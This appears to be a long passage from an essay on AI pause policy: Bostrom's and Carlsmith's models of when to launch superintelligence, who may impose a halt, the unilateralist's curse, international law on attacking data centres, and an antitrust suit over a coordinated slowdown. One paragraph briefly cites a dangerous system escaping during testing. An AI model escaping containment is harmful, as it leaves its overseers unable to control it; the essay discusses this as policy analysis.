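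Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much delay is justified. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not forever. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who fear AI often use.

### Bostrom's model of timing

The model counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes they have 40 years left on average, so 2.5% of them die each year. If superintelligence succeeds, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. On these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance of failure is above about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than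 the 40 they have without it.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

best wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*d* + *r*) ÷ (*d* − *s*)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *d* and *s* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best not to wait. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die, counting only deaths that a successful launch would have prevented.

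Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of what remains each year. At first it falls at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, while waiting costs about 1.9. Waiting barely pays, and the best wait is eight months. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
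| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the risk is high and alignment research is fairly slow. Fast research would soon solve alignment, and very slow research usually makes too little progress to justify the wait.

Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to change. Like Clymer, he expects it to go fastest near the danger, once developers have a system capable of AGI but haven't deployed it. In his examples, the risk from that point falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after the four months and 10.5% a year later. At the 5% rate, another year would remove only half a percentage point, and the best pause is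 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and developers could choose their speed, they would do best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", getting there as fast as possible and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry depends on the model's assumption that AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, which would let developers safely study a dangerous system for as long as they like. That assumption looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack. If a system worth studying can also escape during a test, the most productive months for safety research are dangerous too, and there is more reason to stop earlier.

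### Carlsmith's thresholds and a worked example

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, since about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's figure is an average over the rest of people's lives, whereas Carlsmith's is the rate today, when much of the world is young. Carlsmith's is better for a delay of a few years, though over several decades the people now alive would age and their death rate would rise. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month wait to more than eleven years.

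Carlsmith also estimates that causes other than AI carry an existential risk of about 0.1% a year, meaning the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk and all ordinary deaths, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the existential risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The required cut is at the low end of that range for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and about 0.75 points for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

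With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of what remains each year, the gains shrink as follows:

| Years of delay so far | Remaining risk | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.24 points |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0.08 points |

The yearly gain drops below 0.75 percentage points after about nine years, when the remaining risk is about 7.5%, and below 0.1 points after about 28 years, when it is about 1%. On these numbers, waiting longer than nine years would do people alive today more harm than good, even though nobody would license a power station with a 7.5% chance of killing everyone.

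The starting risk affects the answer less than one might expect. If it is 90%, close to the estimate of MIRI's research leaders, both dates come only 14 years later, at about years 24 and 43. If it is 1%, the first year of delay reduces it by just 0.1 percentage points, so even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has little reason to wait. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would slow AI down over a risk that small without asking how fast research is reducing it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

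### If research stalls or the world grows more dangerous

A halt might deprive safety researchers of the AI systems they need. Suppose the 20% risk then falls each year by only 2% of its remaining level. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, so people now alive are worse off from the start, but humanity's chances of survival keep improving for almost 70 years. The slower the research, the more the case for delay depends on whose interests count.

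If research has stalled for good, more people die during further delay and the risk doesn't fall. But suppose researchers work for ten years without visible results and then make a discovery that cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. If 0.75% of people die each year, about 7.5% die during the wait. That is less than the 10-point reduction in risk, so the delay was worth it even for people already alive. A government that ended the halt after one bad year would have missed the discovery. It should therefore base its decision on what research is likely to achieve, although this also gives supporters of a halt an excuse to keep promising a breakthrough.

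Other dangers may also grow during the halt. If AI helps more people make biological weapons and existential risk from other sources rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the 28 years in the example shrink to 13, or to under seven if the risk reaches 1% a year. In Bostrom's late-pause example, doubling the ordinary death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the arrival of AGI, because new medicines take years to test and distribute.

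Carlsmith notes that a delay would do less harm if weaker AI tools reduced some of the dangers people face during a halt, which they could. The first years after safe superintelligence might also still be dangerous, so postponing it would lose less. Astral Codex Ten expects that as a delay goes on, the risk from AI will fall and other risks will rise until further delay does more harm than good, which it thinks would take decades, not centuries.

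### Future generations, doubtful benefits and people's own wishes

Bostrom's eight months is easy to overturn. The table shows how the best wait changes when the 20% risk still falls by a tenth a year but one other assumption is different:

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| People value each year 3% less than the year before | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | No wait |
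| People can expect 60 more years after superintelligence, not 1,400 | 11 years |
| People give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations | 11 years |

The second and third results are Bostrom's, and the fourth follows from his formula. The last comes from a reader's comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People who make that sacrifice can still expect about 1,000 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, so a little concern for posterity can greatly reduce the risk.

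Bostrom doesn't dispute that future people matter. In 2003 he argued that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces existential risk. He told his critics that he would not endorse the 2026 model's standpoint as the whole of ethics, but that he thinks it is one part worth examining separately. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is fair to the advice about reaching AGI quickly, but less fair to the many cases in which Bostrom finds it best to wait a year or more.

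The promised benefits are also uncertain. Even an aligned superintelligence might extend lives by decades instead of centuries, or its owners might keep the treatments for themselves. Some readers add that a superintelligence controlled by a few people could leave everyone else worse off than dead. The model doesn't include this possibility. Medicine might advance without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that if an effective treatment for ageing were in sight, it might make sense to wait up to 50 years. A halt that lets researchers use narrow medical AI should therefore do less harm than one that doesn't.

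A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people want more than extra years of good life. They want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. The commenter adds that a surgeon would ask the patient what they want. Bostrom replies that people also love their ageing parents, who need superintelligence sooner, and that working out the odds can help a patient decide. But Carlsmith points out that if the paper's model described what people want, they should be obsessed with living long enough to see superintelligence. Hardly anyone is, and it isn't clear that everyone else is making a mistake.

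People's interests also conflict. If a one-year delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year loses by waiting, while a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance is below 0.1%, gains. Bostrom notes that the poor and the sick also have less to lose from an early launch, so giving them extra weight shortens the best delay.

### A leader with only months to spend

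For a company a few months ahead, the harm from delay hardly matters. At Carlsmith's death rate, less than 0.4% of people alive today would die during a six-month stop. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the stop would reduce it by about one percentage point. If the company instead stops for six months just after building AGI, and Bostrom is right about the burst of progress at that stage, the risk would fall by almost seven points. Even a three-week stop would then reduce the risk by more than one point, while about 0.04% of people would die during it.

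Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it is less likely than a government ban to become permanent. But most of the gain is lost if a rival catches up and launches a system that had none of the extra safety work. He suggests that strong evidence of danger might persuade the rival to stop as well, or that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither were ahead. A company that saves its lead for the last stage may have none left by then, which is one argument for stopping early.

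### When a halt should end

The cost of a halt becomes important when it can last for years, because somebody has to decide when to lift it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of a pause becoming an indefinite ban in practice. Bostrom explains that this could happen without anyone planning it, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge could prefer to wait a little longer for the same reasons as before. If only one company pauses, a competitor can end the pause by overtaking it, but no competitor could do this under a tightly enforced worldwide ban.

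Carlsmith warns against requiring a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus before a halt can end. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to this standard because it calls for broad agreement that alignment methods work on superintelligence. Such a standard is easier to defend if one shares MIRI's estimate of the risk, which could also justify decades of delay in the example. Carlsmith would rather approve AI development in stages, with a new safety test at each level of capability. He would also consider relaxing the standards if covert projects were catching up, because strict rules might then hold back only the careful developers.

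Rival countries would have trouble agreeing on who should judge those tests. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's secret methods without passing them to its competitors. If an international body included Chinese staff, the American government would expect any secrets to reach Beijing and perhaps a covert project. Open research, as in Plan A, would avoid this problem, but the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI could eventually help inspectors check a system's safety without revealing how it works.

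Nobody can measure a fall in risk from 8% to 7%, so an agreement can't simply end the halt at a specified level of risk. In one version of his model, Bostrom replaces the fixed launch date with a series of tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers keep working after failures and launch after enough passes. In one scenario, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, they lengthen it from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Even in the model, though, the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

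Governments could instead agree on a date for reviewing the halt, the tests that the next system must pass, and the evidence of research progress that would justify waiting longer. They would also have to decide what happens if they disagree at the review. A halt that lapses unless everyone renews it lets one government end it too soon, while a halt that continues until everyone agrees to lift it lets one government prolong it forever. In the early years, waiting too long does much less harm than ending the halt too soon, because an unnecessary year of delay loses less than one point and a premature launch could carry a 20% risk. After a few decades of falling risk, it may be better to let the halt lapse unless everyone renews it.

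## Who has the right to impose a halt

When governments renew a halt or let it lapse, they decide for billions of people who had no say in it. Whether they have the right to do so is separate from whether the halt would work. A company might one day be able to disable every AI chip on Earth without having any right to do it. Everyone might also ignore a halt that the United Nations had the right to order.

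The ways of using a lead differ a great deal in how far they bind other people. Roughly from least to most, they are:

| Case | Who consented | Who bears the cost | Who can appeal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company withholds its own model | The company | Its investors and would-be customers | Almost nobody, but customers can buy elsewhere | When the company likes |
| Competitors agree to slow down | The companies | Their customers | Customers, in court | When the companies like, or a court stops them |
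| A state denies chips to another | The state that denies them | The other state, and the firms that sell chips | The sellers, at home | When policy changes or the other state makes its own |
| Two powers bind all the rest by treaty | The two powers | Everyone | Other governments, by diplomacy | When the treaty's terms allow |
| One actor disables everyone's hardware | Nobody else | Everyone who relies on the hardware | Nobody | When that actor allows |

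The order is rough, because a harsh chip ban can hurt a country more than a mild treaty would. A company that withholds its own model takes nothing that anyone had a right to. If all the leading companies slow down together, their customers cannot switch to a competitor. A Chinese company cut off from American chips has even less recourse. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, but the United States maintains that it alone can judge what its national security requires.

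Consent is also a matter of degree. Carlsmith places international restraint on a spectrum from one country imposing it on the world to every country joining voluntarily, and notes that threats and rewards blur the difference. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening illegal force. When governments negotiated the convention in 1969, some wanted economic pressure to count as well, but they settled for a declaration condemning it. China would therefore be bound by a deal it signed under Salib's threat, though it might feel little loyalty to the deal.

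### Arguments for acting without consent

Most people accept that a bystander may use force to stop someone from killing a third person, if the force is necessary and does less harm than it prevents. Supporters of an imposed halt apply this principle to AI. If building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of killing everybody, the builder imposes that risk on eight billion people, hardly any of whom agreed to it, and the expected toll is 800 million deaths.

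This is a good answer to the complaint that a halt binds people who never consented to it, because the danger also threatens people who never consented to it. Carlsmith concludes that if a company's mistake could kill every living human, domestic law could reasonably forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards.

Part of the argument from necessity is that asking first can take too long. In the debate over pivotal acts, one supporter imagined a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. Approving and distributing it in the usual way could take decades, and a great many people would die in the meantime, so the supporter thought that whoever had it should release it. An opponent had earlier compared pivotal acts to a virus engineered to make people favour a ban on dangerous virus research.

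These arguments support the claim that somebody may stop a dangerous project, but they don't establish who may do it. A passenger may grab the wheel from a reckless driver without gaining the right to run the country's roads. And a company that builds an AI strong enough to disable everyone else's hardware has already exposed the world to the risk it objects to, since it can't be sure its own AI is safe.

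Proportionality normally limits defensive force, but it does little to limit force used to prevent extinction. An act that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, so on paper it could justify killing a million people. A group that slightly overestimated the benefit could do enormous harm in good conscience. A lot therefore depends on how far anyone should trust one group's estimate.

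### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each of several well-meaning groups can act alone on everyone's behalf. Whether the act happens depends on the group that views it most favourably, and that group is also the most likely to have overestimated the act's value.

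Suppose five groups could each disable the world's AI hardware, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each group studies the question carefully and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. With ten groups it would be 65%.

The groups could instead agree to act only if enough of them are in favour. Suppose that each would also recognise a beneficial act 90% of the time:

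| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote prevents nearly all harmful acts and blocks almost no beneficial ones, while giving everyone a veto would block a beneficial act 41% of the time. Members of real groups read the same papers and share blind spots, so their errors aren't independent. This weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes a vote less useful.

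"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that actors who could each impose a halt alone talk first and, if they still disagree, defer to what the group as a whole would decide. If only one company is far enough ahead to act, the curse doesn't arise, and the only risk of error is that company's own 10%. But when leads are a matter of weeks, several companies would gain the ability to impose a halt at almost the same time.

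The curse applies equally to building superintelligence. If five companies could each launch it, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly believing that its system was safe, there would be the same 41% chance that at least one would launch an unsafe system. People who want a halt can therefore use this argument at least as well as their opponents, as long as the decision to halt is made collectively.

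### The vulnerable world and its police

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most ambitious case for strong global enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, cities might not have survived if anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current.

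The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns. They also can't reliably solve global problems together, and some people's motives would lead them to use the black ball.

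In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers two main remedies, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock. He acknowledges how useful this would be to a tyrant. He presents the hypothesis as a reason to develop the capacity for such policing and governance, but one that other reasons may outweigh.

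AI is a good candidate for what Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. But an AI halt would not yet need mass surveillance, because inspectors can watch data centres and mostly leave people alone. That will change as dangerous training needs less hardware. Restricting research would delay this, but a government would have to watch researchers to enforce the restrictions.

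The economist Bryan Caplan set out the main objection to this kind of remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have ended partly because foreign rivals defeated them or showed their people a better life. A world government would have no rivals, so a tyranny that captured it might last forever, which Caplan suggested could be worse than extinction. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres cites Bostrom's surveillance system as an example of what people may justify if they put humanity's long-term potential above everything else. Bostrom's urn metaphor also represents defence poorly, because one invention can counter another, and people disagree about whether aligned AI could contain a rogue one.

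A halt could concentrate power even without a world government, because governments are slow to give up emergency powers. Egypt kept its emergency law in force almost without a break from 1967 to 2012. In an informal conversation recorded in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to the group Anima Labs argues that politics would make it "virtually impossible" to lift a pause, because everyone whom AI threatens economically would campaign to keep it. This is a guess, but those people would have a real incentive to do so.

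A halt is less likely to lead to tyranny if it also binds whoever enforces it. MIRI's draft treaty meets that condition on paper. Chip controls don't, and neither does a company that destroys everyone's hardware but its own. Racing can also concentrate power, because the winner might control a superintelligence. Fear of tyranny therefore doesn't by itself favour letting the race continue.

### What the law says about attacking a data centre

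The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack, however dangerous the model may turn out to be.

Some governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the standard that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set in 1841, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from a data centre that might produce superintelligence in six months doesn't meet this standard.

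The closest precedent is Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, which Israel defended as a way to prevent a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously and said Iraq was entitled to redress. A government that bombed a data centre would find the attack harder to justify, because most data centres also serve civilian customers.

Sabotage by computer can still violate the UN Charter's ban on force. The Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force. Pleading necessity wouldn't help much, since the UN's International Law Commission says that necessity can't excuse aggression. The threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction probably violate the Charter too, at least when they include missiles.

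The Security Council could lawfully order every state to stop dangerous AI development by declaring it a threat to peace. But the United States and China each have a veto, so in practice the Council can't act against either of the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

Under Plan A, the two countries would instead agree in advance that each may destroy the other's data centres after a violation. This consent is a better legal basis than any claim of self-defence. But if one country withdrew its consent during a crisis, nobody could settle the legal argument in time.

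A company has no right of self-defence under the UN Charter. If it disabled other people's hardware, it would commit a crime in almost any country.

### Countries with no part in the decision

The Vienna Convention also says that a treaty creates no obligations for a country that hasn't consented to it. So the United States and China can't bind India or Brazil by signing a treaty with each other. They could press other countries to join, or use the Security Council, which in 2004 ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups (Resolution 1540).

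An AI treaty could cause resentment if its two sponsors kept frontier models that everyone else had to do without, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members renounced them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The members first agreed to this for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995, and all five still have their weapons. India, which considers the treaty discriminatory, never joined and built its own bomb.

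It is hard to say whether the countries left out of the decision would choose a halt. They have a reason to want one, because they face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but would get little of the profit from a race. But many of them also lose more people to diseases that better AI might help cure. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may forbid a merely risky activity, but must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. On that principle, the powers behind a halt would owe other countries compensation, perhaps free access to narrow medical AI.

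### The lawsuit over slowing down

Agreements among competitors to slow down bind far fewer people, but they are the kind of restraint that has already reached a court. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

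Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

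The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Amodei published a proposal and the others praised it, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a deal to hold back. The suit also cites the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but the employees were asking the US government to act, and American law generally protects such petitions even when competitors make them together.

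A real agreement to pause would face much more legal risk, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it. A pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

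Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test and the others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, higher if the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and highest if they make a formal agreement. The commitments and penalties that would enforce the pause are also the evidence a plaintiff would need, and a company that lost in court could owe triple damages. The fear of a lawsuit may deter even milder cooperation such as joint safety testing, as Felstead had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

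Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to get an antitrust exemption through Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked for a broad exemption and that the administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

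Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. His suspicion has some basis, because companies wouldn't need an exemption to obey a binding safety law. But asking for both makes sense when Congress hasn't passed such a law and the president has rejected calls for one.

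Clearer guidance from regulators might make an antitrust exemption unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether safety cooperation among competitors needs such guidance or already fits within existing law. In a March article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that regulators promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before condemning it. That promise would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. An American waiver also wouldn't apply in the European Union, whose competition rules specifically mention agreements that limit "technical development". Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds.

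*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately, without waiting for such a law. The five legislators' statement does not shield such an agreement from federal antitrust law, because a state can do that only by adopting the agreement as policy and supervising it.

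### What might make a halt legitimate

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that a slowdown needs public authority behind it. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects evaluators either to look for jobs at the companies or to be outmatched by them. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

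The state legislators want independent verification and insist that their framework does not replace government action. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both companies and national governments. The essay treats the race as a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate only if it is confident that the others will too, so the sides need assurance from a witness they all trust. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't give a rival government that assurance. The assembly would give a say to people whom a two-power treaty leaves out, but governments could ignore it.

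Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests caution about the end date, because a fixed end date protects nobody if those who benefit from the arrangement can extend it. Sharing the benefits of AI would give the other countries a reason to stay in the pause, and under Nozick's principle they are owed a share anyway.

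Within a country, an elected legislature can pass a law imposing a halt, courts can hear appeals and a later legislature can repeal it. No equivalent system exists between states, and people disagree about whether anyone should build one. They also disagree about whether an unelected government can consent to a halt for its citizens, and whether a large majority of countries may coerce one that refuses.

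The hardest disagreement is over a leader that has tried every lawful route, failed, and believes that a rival is about to destroy the world. International law gives it no right to strike first unless an armed attack is at least imminent. Many people would feel that it was morally justified in acting if its belief were true. But nobody else could check the belief in time, and the leader would feel just as certain if it were wrong.
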